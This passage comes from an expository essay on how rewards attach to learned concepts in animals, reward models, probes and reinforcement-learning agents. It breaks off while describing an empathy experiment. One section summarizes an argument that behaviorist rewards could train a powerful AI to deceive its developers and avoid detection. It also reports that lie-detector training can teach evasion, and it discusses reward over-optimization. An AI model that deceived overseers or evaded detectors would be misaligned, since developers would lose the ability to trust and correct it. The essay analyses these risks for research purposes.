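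Millidge's idea that concern generalizes from one's own pain could still hold even though people with psychopathy appear to have the shared concept without the concern. If their own pain and punishment affect them weakly, they have less aversion to generalize. A 2025 study of dementia, *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, found a hint of this in about 40 patients. Those with more callous traits were less averse to harming others and somewhat less averse to harming themselves. A better test would use people who react normally to their own pain. If they understood other people's pain just as well but did not mind it, a shared concept and a normal dislike of pain would not be enough to produce concern.

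## What could play the same role in language models and deep reinforcement learners

People with psychopathy can understand another person's distress without being troubled by it. A language model trained only to predict text is somewhat similar. Its training text describes many injuries, and it can convincingly continue a story about someone with a broken leg, but it will write a visitor who is cruel to that person as readily as one who is kind. Developers then train the model with rewards, which have to connect to concepts it has already learned.

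In animals, the connection between innate reward circuits and learned concepts seems to depend on innate detectors, learned predictors, independent teaching signals, gates, and lifelong correction. Artificial systems have some of these in other forms.

| System | Source of the teaching signal | Learned predictor | Gate | Correction after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, on Byrnes's account | Innate circuits with their own senses | Many, each reading the world model | Attention and learning rates | Continues for life |
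| Game player with a score | The game's program | An estimate of future score | None | Usually stops |
| Agent with a world model | The environment's program | A reward predictor reading the world model | Real events correct it, imagined ones do not | Usually stops |
| Language model with a reward model | People's choices between texts | The reward model | None | Only if developers collect new choices |
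| Model rewarded through a probe | Labels from people or another model | The probe | Usually none | Usually stops |

### A score from the environment

A deep reinforcement learner is a neural network with many layers that learns from rewards. In a video game, the network takes in the screen image and outputs the next move, usually with an estimate of the future score. The game's program counts the points, so it serves as both the detector and the source of primary reward. This avoids the grounding problem because the program already records where every object is, such as the ghosts and pellets in Pac-Man. A programmer can attach points to those records without knowing how the network represents ghosts or pellets.

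The network's estimate can then attach to specific learned concepts. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program, learning that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad unless they have turned blue.

Outside a game, no program records a friend's distress. The score also depends only on what the learner does. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes in a post on its behavioral selection model a circuit that makes an AI more likely to grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuits that led to it, whatever those circuits might make the AI do in other situations.

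### World models and prediction

An agent with a learned world model most closely resembles the animal. It learns to predict what will happen next, and a separate predictor estimates how much reward each situation will bring. The predictor scores the situations the agent imagines while planning, and the reward the agent actually receives when it acts corrects the predictor. Byrnes's predictor for spiders works in much the same way.

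According to the essay in Asterisk, developers use such agents for games and robotics, but no current AI learns fully continuously. These agents usually predict one total reward instead of many separate reactions, and nothing in them responds to other agents' feelings unless a programmer adds it. If an agent's reward is purely selfish, Byrnes's objection to Millidge applies, and experience should soon remove any concern for others that the agent generalized from its own pain.

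Byrnes holds that prediction, not reward, trains the brain's world model. In a simple deep reinforcement learner, however, reward changes the same weights that represent the world. Such a learner can still end up with a world model. In *Cartpole Swingup with Observational Dropout*, researchers sometimes hid the environment from an agent. The agent developed a world model that filled the gaps, although nobody had trained it to predict.

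Language models fall in between. They acquire most of their concepts by predicting text, but later training with rewards usually adjusts the same weights, so it can also change how they represent the world.

### Reward models

No program can count how considerate a reply is. Developers therefore show people two replies to the same message, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The message and one reply go in, and a single number $r$ comes out. For each pair, training reduces the loss

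$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a person would choose the preferred reply. If the preferred reply scores 1 point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss. A reward model therefore has no natural zero between good and bad, whereas an animal's primary rewards are positive or negative from the start.

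A reward model is generally a language model itself, as Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) point out in *Features as Rewards*. It therefore has concepts such as an apology or an insult before anyone labels a reply, and the labels only need to indicate which concepts matter. They mark the occasions when the right learned concept is active, as a cry or a frightened face might for an animal.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose training changes only a final set of weights $w_i$ on fixed concepts $x_i$. One comparison then changes each weight by

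$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\,\big[1 - \sigma(\Delta r)\big]\,\big(x_i^{\text{preferred}} - x_i^{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores. This is nearly the rule for the spider predictor, with 1 as the teaching signal and $\sigma(\Delta r)$ as the prediction. But any concept that is equally active in both replies cancels out. If both replies mention Anna's leg and only one expresses sympathy, sympathy gains weight and the leg does not. A comparison can thus be more selective than a fright, which strengthened the boy's links to the spider and the cellar corner equally. If the preferred replies also tend to be longer, however, length gains weight too, until people compare replies in which length and sympathy don't go together.

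After this training, the reward model scores new replies, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce replies that score higher. The reward model's prediction serves as the reward, and no innate circuit overrides it when it is wrong. Its mistakes remain unless developers collect new comparisons.

### Over-optimization

Reward models have a weakness like the one that makes a gull chick peck at a red rod. As a language model learns to earn higher scores from one, its replies first improve by human standards and then get worse, which researchers call *over-optimization*.

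Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and trained other reward models on its choices. They then selected replies using one of these imitations and checked the results with the original. In one method, called best-of-$n$, a language model writes $n$ replies and the imitation picks its favorite. The improvement according to the original was roughly

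$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the replies away from what the language model would normally write. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast replies improve at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the imitation's errors accumulate. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the peak would come at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 replies. The whole benefit would be gone at $d = 4$. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained language models directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

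An earlier workshop paper, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), suggests a reason. It highlighted the parts of an input that affect the score and found that learned reward functions often relied on accidental features of the environment. All of these preferences came from training, so they are another case of exaggeration without an innate detector.

Byrnes points out that developers limit the damage by restricting how much this training can change the language model. Without a limit, he says, the model might write "bean" over and over. Like keeping red rods out of the gull's nest, the restriction leaves the detector as crude as before.

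### Emotion concepts in a language model

A reward could also draw on concepts inside the language model being trained. For concern about others, the most relevant are concepts of emotion, which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the corresponding stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. The result is a direction in the model's activity space, which they call an emotion vector.

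The vectors respond to the meaning of a whole situation. In one test, a user felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was more active at a dose of 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, although the user expressed the same relief both times. The vector apparently reflected the danger, which the user had not noticed.

Emotion vectors also affect what the model prefers. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and used the choices to rate each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303. Learned emotion concepts can therefore influence choices directly, but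 the vectors do not work as a reward, because they affect the current reply without changing the model's weights. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the results do not imply that the model feels anything.

Millidge's account depends on whether a learner represents its own state and another's in the same way. In Claude, the answer depends on who is speaking. In generated dialogues where each speaker had a separately chosen emotion, Claude represented the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion in nearly perpendicular directions. These directions were not tied to particular characters. The Assistant's sadness during its own turn was represented much like the user's sadness during the user's turn, and the pattern was the same for two characters called Person 1 and Person 2.

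Suppose an engineer trained a linear readout to detect the Assistant's sadness during the Assistant's turns. During those turns, the directions for the two speakers' sadness are nearly orthogonal. The readout's response scales with the cosine of the angle between them, so it would hardly react to the user's sadness, and Millidge's spillover would be almost absent. During the user's turns, the user is the current speaker, so the readout would react strongly to the user's sadness and the spillover would be almost complete.

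A signal for whose turn it is would remove the ambiguity, and chat software already marks the turns. Combining that marker with the readout would resemble the step in Byrnes's account where an innate circuit combines a sign that someone else is present with a predictor of feeling. But the model has no counterpart to the body that trains this predictor in an animal. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting representation of the Assistant's emotional state, only of whichever emotion mattered for the text at hand. Claude therefore has no separate fear signal that could teach it what a cry means, as a rat's own fear seems to do.

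### Finding a concept through its word

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, describe another way to find concepts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the model's vocabulary (a word or part of a word), they calculated the direction of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce it, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to separate a general readiness to use a word from the word's role in one particular sentence.

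Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, but they have a large influence. In one test, the model silently chose soccer when asked to think of a sport. When the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, it reported rugby. In a broader test, they split each concept's representation into a part made up of these directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Gurnee and colleagues compare this small set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes a few of the brain's contents available for reasoning and speech.

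A language model's vocabulary is a fixed list, so an engineer knows before training which output stands for "pain" and can later trace that output back to the activity that leads to it. Genes lack this advantage because the cortex has no such list. This tracing method is approximate, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that have a single-token name.

The study also compared models before and after their training as assistants. Reactions such as empathy appeared in this set of representations while the model was still reading the user's message, but only after that training. The model had presumably already learned the concept of empathy by predicting text, and the later training made it part of how the Assistant reacts to people.

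### Probes as rewards

Engineers can also take a reward from probes, the simple classifiers of internal activity to which Byrnes compares his learned predictor. Prasad and colleagues used probes as rewards to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, a language model from Google. Their method has four steps:

1. Gemma answers factual questions, and a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checks the claims with a web search.
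2. Probes learn to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's internal activity.
3. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
4. Other probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, score the retraction or correction. Reinforcement learning uses this score, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of the 58 points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, 13 from the corrections themselves, and only 10 from the trained model making fewer errors. It made about as many claims as before (63.4 per answer versus 63.6), so it had not simply become more cautious. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini judge every correction would have cost an estimated $344,000.

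Probes also selected good corrections better than Gemma's own written ratings did, by nearly 15 percentage points with 256 candidates. Gemma's activity evidently contained information about accuracy that its ratings did not. Quality was still rising at 256 candidates, with no sign of over-optimization, but that is only about $d = 2.1$ on Gao and colleagues' scale, so it could still decline with more candidates. Gemini supplied the training labels and did most of the final evaluation, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes without lowering their measured success. Training against a readout can also change what the readout measures. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training with a lie detector can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector.

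Unlike an animal's predictors, these probes stop learning before reinforcement learning begins. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a probe that keeps learning. It uses a language model's internal activity to predict how much reward the model will get from a verifier, a program that checks answers. After each training step, the actual rewards correct the probe. Its predictions were often more accurate than those of a separate network trained for the same purpose. The probe resembles Byrnes's predictor, with the verifier as the innate circuit, except that its prediction never replaces the reward and only provides a baseline for judging whether an answer earned more or less reward than expected.

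Other methods take the teaching signal from the learner itself. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a model's confidence in its own answers as its only reward. The model did as well on mathematical benchmarks as one trained by the same method with external rewards, and better on programming tasks. But *No Free Lunch* (2025) explains that such rewards measure how strongly the model favors particular outputs, so a confident mistake can receive as much reward as a confident correct answer. The method probably works by bringing out knowledge the model already has.

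*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes an agent that assesses its progress in words at each step. Training converts these assessments into rewards and adds them to a reward from the environment. The paper predicts that better agents will assess themselves more reliably and so improve further. Errors in the assessments could also reinforce themselves, as they could in a gosling's self-trained predictor for "mother", but the environment's reward should prevent this in the agent by providing an outside check.

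### Rewards for behavior and rewards for thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on a learner's visible actions or the state of the world. Game scores fit this definition, as do ordinary reward models, which read only the finished text. He believes that human social rewards are different because they depend partly on what a person is thinking. For example, the thought of Anna's leg becomes unpleasant to the woman on the telephone although she has done nothing and seen nothing. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes also calls such rewards "interpretability-based" because they require a circuit that reads the learner's thoughts. He gives a reward for curiosity as a nonsocial example.

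By this definition, Prasad and colleagues' reward is still behaviorist, even though it comes from a probe. During training, the probe reads a frozen copy of the original Gemma while that copy processes text written by the model being trained. The same text therefore always earns the same reward, whatever happened inside the model that wrote it. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) describes a reward that depends on more than the text. It adds a small reward model that scores reasoning from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text, because different internal processes can produce identical written reasoning and would otherwise earn identical rewards. This comes closer to rewarding thoughts, but it aims to improve reasoning and does not address another person's welfare.

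The distinction matters to Byrnes because he thinks behaviorist rewards would eventually lead a powerful AI to deceive its developers. A judge can punish only the lies it detects, so the AI always gets more reward by avoiding detection but sometimes gets less by being honest. Training should therefore gradually favor the motive to avoid detection. He does not think developers can solve this by setting traps and punishing the AI when it falls for them, since a prisoner caught escaping several times will still leave if the guards disappear. He considers present language models less exposed to this problem because they get most of their abilities from predicting text, and rewards play a smaller part.

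Byrnes identifies a real gap in what behaviorist rewards can teach, but he doesn't establish how often training would produce such a motive. His argument also partly applies to rewards for thoughts, since an imperfect readout would miss some bad thoughts just as a judge misses some lies. He acknowledges that he has not explained exactly how the argument fails for rewards like those in the human brain. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says his hypotheses about human social instincts still need experimental data, especially detailed maps of the brain's wiring.

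## Whether the same reward would attach to the same features in another architecture

An artificial network given a copy of the circuits behind human sympathy would still differ from the brain in *architecture*, the arrangement of its units and connections. Even a perfect copy would have the same effect only if the network formed roughly the same concept of a friend's distress as a person does, and if the reward attached to that concept rather than to something that usually accompanies it, such as a raised voice.

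### How researchers compare concepts

Comparing two networks unit by unit tells us little, because the 40th unit in one has no special relation to the 40th unit in the other. Researchers compare relations between inputs instead. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, or vector, and similar inputs get vectors that lie close together. For each of $n$ inputs, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in network A, and let $N_B(i)$ be the $k$ closest in network B. The average overlap is

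$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

If a photograph of a nurse has ten nearest neighbors in each network and four are the same, the photograph contributes 0.4 to the measure. The measure can also compare a vision network with a language model if the first receives photographs and the second receives their captions.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to argue that networks are converging on a common representation of the world. It compared 78 vision networks that differed in architecture, training method and data. Those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision networks more closely.

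However, the match between vision and language reached only 0.16. The test used ten neighbors among 1,024 pairs, so two unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. The match is well above chance, but fewer than two neighbors in ten were the same. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. A network that must perform many tasks has fewer workable representations available, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favor simple solutions. They also derive convergence for an idealized world. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that observations $a$ and $b$ occur close together in time. Certain networks that learn which observations go together end up with vectors $f$ that satisfy

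$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where the left side measures the similarity of two vectors and $c$ is a constant. The right side depends on how often things coincide, not on whether the network receives pictures or words. If smoke accompanied fire equally often in photographs and in sentences, and each was equally common in both, the two networks would represent smoke and fire as equally similar. The letter-detection experiment relied on the same principle when it identified letters by what tends to follow them.

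The derivation assumes that pictures and words each preserve all the information about the underlying events, which real pictures and words don't do. Huh and colleagues point out that touch conveys shape but not color, and that a photograph can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech. More detailed captions matched photographs better, as expected if missing information limits the match. A friend's distress may be a hard case because a network trained on text or video receives no signals from a body in pain.

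Two networks can arrange their concepts alike but represent them with entirely different numbers, so a predictor trained on one would not work on the other. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem for text-embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a vector. Their method learns to translate one model's vectors into another's without needing both models' vectors for any passage. The translations came close to the second model's own vectors, even when the models differed in architecture, size and training data. An engineer might therefore be able to move a readout for some concept from one model to another without new labels. But all these models learned from text, which makes the task much easier than moving a readout from a brain to a machine.

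### How much of the similarity is real

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger networks can look more alike by accident. On some measures, longer vectors produce higher scores even if the numbers in them are random. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks allow more comparisons, so their best match will score higher by chance.

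To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of photographs and captions many times and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Let $\tau$ be the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

so a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if $\tau$ is 0.4, and 0 if $\tau$ is 0.5 or more.

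The correction was applied to 204 pairs of vision networks and language models. On a common measure of the vectors' overall arrangement, it lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision networks from 0.86 to 0.45. When the match was measured by shared neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Better networks were increasingly alike in which inputs they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them.

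The dispute continues. In September, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported that the overall pattern of relations also converges, and that the agreement weakens as the measure requires distances to match more exactly. In October, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove a trend in the overall arrangement, so Gröger and colleagues' result does not rule out such a trend.

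For a learned predictor, shared neighbors probably matter more than the overall arrangement. A predictor that has learned to respond to several examples of distress will respond mainly to new cases near them. So if those examples have the same neighbors in two networks, the predictor should generalize from them similarly in both.

Other papers question where the similarity comes from. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Networks with random weights were even more alike than trained ones. Much of the similarity between these models therefore seems to come from their shared architecture, which a brain does not have. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence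 overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what networks converge to and that different measures give inconsistent results.

The claim of convergence also faces a philosophical difficulty, the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs in response to both people and shop mannequins. It might represent people, with mannequins as mistakes, or anything shaped like a person. Two networks could match closely on a set of test photographs and still differ in which of these they represent, especially if the set contained no mannequins. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in a task.

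Most of these comparisons use networks that classify images or predict text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in world models that predict the results of actions.

### Two features that predict the same reward

Now suppose two networks do share a concept of a person. A fixed circuit rewards both networks whenever three dark blobs appear in a top-heavy arrangement, a cue that may attract newborns to faces. Let $c$ be 1 when the blobs are in view and $p$ be 1 when a person is present. Each is 1 half the time, and they agree in 95% of cases. Out of 1,000 training moments, 25 might have blobs without a person, as with some electrical sockets, and 25 might have a person without blobs, as when someone faces away.

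A predictor that always predicted half a unit of reward would have an average squared error of 0.25. One that used only the person would have an error of 0.05, and one that used only the blobs would have an error of zero. Either feature alone removes at least 80% of the error, and the two features disagree in only 50 of 1,000 moments.

Suppose a network represents the blobs with strength $s_c$ and the person with strength $s_p$. Let $u_c$ and $u_p$ be what each feature adds to the predicted reward. Under the same error-correcting rule as in the spider example, their average changes are

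$$\Delta u_c = \alpha s_c^2\,(0.5 - 0.5u_c - 0.475u_p)$$

$$\Delta u_p = \alpha s_p^2\,(0.475 - 0.475u_c - 0.5u_p)$$

Both start at 0, so the reward at first favors the blobs by only 0.5 to 0.475. The strengths matter far more because they are squared, so doubling a feature's strength makes it gain four times as fast. The table shows the result after the large initial error has gone.

| How the network represents the features | Predicted reward for blobs alone | Predicted reward for a person alone |
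|---|---|---|
| Blobs twice as strongly | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Both equally | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Person twice as strongly | 0.19 | 0.78 |

All three networks received the same reward and had the same experiences. One now responds mostly to sockets and another mostly to people, only because they represented the two features with different strengths beforehand.

Further training would gradually remove this difference, but about 40 to 60 times more slowly than the initial learning. If learning stops after a critical period, as in imprinting, much of the difference would remain. Longer training would also produce the wrong result for the engineer. Because the reward follows the blobs, every network would end up responding fully to a socket and not at all to a person facing away.

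One solution is to keep the cue out of the predictor's input, as Ullman and colleagues did when they used movement to train a detector to find hands in still images. A predictor that receives no information about the blobs has to use something else. The presence of a person is a good candidate, but so are hair and clothing, and the network's biases would again influence which one it uses.

### Which feature wins in practice

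The best-known example with real agents comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents could still get past the enemies, but they often missed the coin and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In training, running to the end had always led to the coin, so the agents earned the same reward whichever of the two they pursued.

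More varied training largely solves the problem. The more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the less often agents ignored it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the right goal by training further on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about rewards there. Scattering the coins works because the designer knows which two features to separate. It would be much harder to list every feature that usually accompanies a friend's distress.

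CoinRun shows that a reward can leave the choice of feature open, but not whether that choice depends on the architecture. Experiments with image classifiers address this more directly. In 2020 Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen trained networks on images in which two features predicted the correct label equally well. The networks mainly learned to represent the feature that was easier to read from their activity before training. Sometimes an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. Hermann and other colleagues reported in 2024 that linear models showed relatively little of this bias toward easier features, but adding one hidden layer was enough to produce it. The sockets example uses a linear rule, so it may underestimate how long such a bias lasts in a deep network.

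Which features a network learns easily depends partly on its architecture. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always named the shape, while standard convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, mostly named the texture. Vision transformers, which can compare distant parts of an image from the first layer, tended to choose the shape more often than convolutional networks did. A very large one that Dehghani and colleagues described in 2023 chose the shape 87% of the time.

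In 2025 Burgert and colleagues re-examined that contrast by removing shape, texture or color information separately instead of making two kinds conflict. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on small, local pieces of shape, not on texture. Modern training methods and newer architectures, such as vision transformers, reduced this reliance. The architectures do seem to differ, but "texture bias" is probably a poor description of the difference, some of which comes from training. These networks learned from labels, so the results apply to reward only by analogy.

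### Chicks and artificial agents in matching chambers

Justin Wood's group at Indiana University has made the most direct comparison between animals and artificial learners. The researchers hatch chicks in darkness and raise each one alone in a chamber where two screens display virtual objects. They raise artificial agents in a copy of the chamber built in a video-game engine. If an agent behaves differently from a chick, the visual surroundings are unlikely to be the reason.

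In one experiment, chicks spent a week with a single object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees, and could later recognize it from 11 new ranges of angles. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether artificial networks could learn to do this from the same views. They trained convolutional networks and transformers without labels, using 10,000 images from each version of a virtual chamber. The networks developed similar recognition skills, and those trained using the order in which the images appeared also tended to succeed and fail at the same angles as the chicks. Another paper from the group, *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, reached a similar conclusion about transformers, which many researchers had expected to need far more data.

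On this evidence, a chick, a convolutional network and a transformer can all learn a usable concept of an object from much the same experience. But Pandey and colleagues measured recognition with a simple classifier that used labels to identify the relevant activity, whereas an agent would have to identify it from reward alone.

In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) raised 312 agents, all with the same small convolutional network. Each agent received one of three curiosity rewards for novel or unpredictable input. A rocking object is harder to predict than a blank wall, so curiosity might keep an agent near the object.

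| | Time near the object (vs. a blank screen) | Share that imprinted | Share that recognized the object from new angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicks | 88% | 100% | 87% |
| Agents | 59% | 37% | 5% |

Agents whose curiosity reward came from failing to predict the results of their own actions spent 67% of their time near the object, while those rewarded for novel input spent 50%, which is chance. In the recognition test, 21% of all the agents preferred an unfamiliar object. Pixel by pixel, that object usually resembled the training images more closely than the right object did when seen from a new angle.

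Agents with the same curiosity reward in the same chamber differed only in their random starting weights and what they happened to experience, yet some came to seek out the object and others didn't. Any comparison of architectures therefore needs many agents of each kind, or chance differences between agents may look like effects of architecture.

Curiosity is also a difficult reward to hold constant. Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, used agents whose reward was essentially

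$$r_t = \lVert \hat{x}_{t+1} - x_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the agent's own encoding of the next image and $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ is its prediction of that encoding. Two agents facing the same scene will get different rewards if they encode it differently or if one has learned more about it. Copying the formula into a new architecture doesn't copy the reward.

Lee and colleagues got the same behavior from small, medium and large networks. Their agents lived in groups and learned to gather, plausibly because their companions were the least predictable things around. The reward was not defined in terms of other agents. The behavior also depended on limiting learning to a critical period. If one thing is much more rewarding than everything else, the details of the network may matter less.

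*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak et al., 2024) provides more relevant evidence because it fixed the reward and varied the network. Agents earned a reward equal to the share of their view that the object filled. During training, one object always rotated in front of the same background. The researchers then tested whether agents and chicks could recognize it against new backgrounds.

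| Learner | Number that learned to approach the object | Recognized it regardless of background |
|---|---|---|
| Chicks | All | Yes |
| Small convolutional network | 30 of 30 | No |
| Medium network | 30 of 30 | No |
| Large network | 28 of 30 | No |
| Small network with retina-like motion processing | 26 of 30 | No |
| Small network with short-term memory | 30 of 30 | No |
| Small network trained ten times longer | 26 of 30 | No |

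The chicks preferred the familiar object against any background, but the agents with the small network chose at random when both objects appeared on the familiar background or both appeared on new ones. These agents had apparently learned to approach a combination of object and background. The reward depended only on the object, but the familiar background had always appeared with it.

Garimella and colleagues also gave agents visual systems already trained on large collections of images, including Segment Anything, a network that outlines the objects in a picture. These agents failed as well, even though parts of some of the visual systems correctly separated the object from its background. The researchers suggest that the agents had trouble discovering which features to use, rather than lacking useful ones. If they are right, a network can have the right concept and still attach the reward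 to something else.

The researchers think the chicks may have used motion to separate the object from the background. The object rotated while the background stayed still, so a brain that learned mainly about moving things would not connect the two. Motion would then be another gate on learning. Motion processing did not help the agents that had it, perhaps because it picks out a moving object only while the viewer stands still. When an agent turns its head, the background moves across its view too.

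The artificial networks all made the same kind of mistake, one that the chicks did not make. This suggests that replacing one ordinary network with another may matter less than replacing a brain with a network. But the reward may have differed too. The game engine calculated exactly how much of the view the object filled, whereas nobody knows what signal rewards a chick for staying near its object. The agents also had simple bodies and no needs such as warmth or food. In a March talk, Samantha Wood (2026), one of the group's leaders, argued that animal-like abilities can emerge when flexible, general-purpose networks are combined with bodies suited to particular tasks. If so, an engineer who copied a reward circuit might also have to copy the parts of the body that guide what the animal sees.

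### How portable the connection is

Two architectures are more likely to attach the same reward to the same features if they share concepts, because a reward cannot attach to a concept that a learner does not have. But the agents with pretrained visual systems suggest that shared concepts are not enough. If a cue and a concept nearly always occur together, the reward hardly distinguishes them, and which one it attaches to may depend on small differences in how easily a network can use each. The reward can distinguish them better if they often occur apart in the learner's experience, as with coins scattered over the last fifth of a level. The variety of a learner's experience may therefore matter at least as much as its architecture.

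People get a lot of this variety. They hear actors cry, see friends hide their pain and learn of accidents by phone. These occasions would help only if the innate circuits responded to them correctly; otherwise they would just be more examples of the cue without the concept. A machine with a copied reward circuit and a narrow range of experience could easily come to care about the sound of crying rather than the person who is suffering.

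Nobody seems to have tested whether one innate-style reward would attach to the same features across a range of architectures. An experiment could use the three-blob circuit from the example above, in a virtual world where agents live with companions that have faces. Every agent would have the same circuit, reading the camera image directly so that its output did not depend on the network. Convolutional networks, transformers and recurrent networks would each need perhaps a hundred random starts. The blobs and the companions would be present or absent together in 95% of training moments.

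With learning switched off, the researchers would then test each agent with a companion facing away and with three blobs on a box. If $R_p$ is the agent's response to the companion without the blobs and $R_c$ its response to the blobs without a companion, then

$$D = R_p - R_c$$

is positive if the reward has mainly attached to the companion and negative if it has mainly attached to the cue. For the three networks in the sockets example, $D$ would be –0.61, 0 and 0.59. If the average $D$ differed between architectures by much more than it varied among random starts of the same architecture, the connection would not be portable without adjustment.

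Before giving any rewards, the researchers should also measure how easily a simple readout can detect each feature in each network, and how many neighbors the networks share. If ease of detection predicted $D$, an engineer could check a new architecture in advance. If networks with more shared neighbors also had more similar values of $D$, convergence would be useful evidence that a reward will carry over. Repeating the experiment with the cue and the companion agreeing in 80% or 60% of training moments would show how much variety in training is needed to overcome a network's biases.

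Chicks hatched in darkness could take a version of the same test with companions shown on a screen. The images should have realistic surfaces, because *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks failed to recognize line drawings of objects they could otherwise recognize. Researchers could find out whether the chick's own innate reward attaches to the cue or to the companion, although they could not install the three-blob circuit in a chick.

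## Artificial agents given empathy-like rewards

Researchers have built several artificial agents whose rewards or internal activity depend partly on another agent. Most operate in small, simple worlds, where it is easy to see which parts of the biological connection the agent learned and which its designer supplied.

### Imagining oneself in another's place

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, gave a robot a version of the golden rule, in which it judges another's situation by how good that situation would be for itself. The robot shares a grid with a cat that wanders at random, and it earns 1 point for every step it keeps working, up to 500 steps. In a collision, whichever of the two was above or to the right harms the other. The game ends if the robot is harmed, while a harmed cat disappears.

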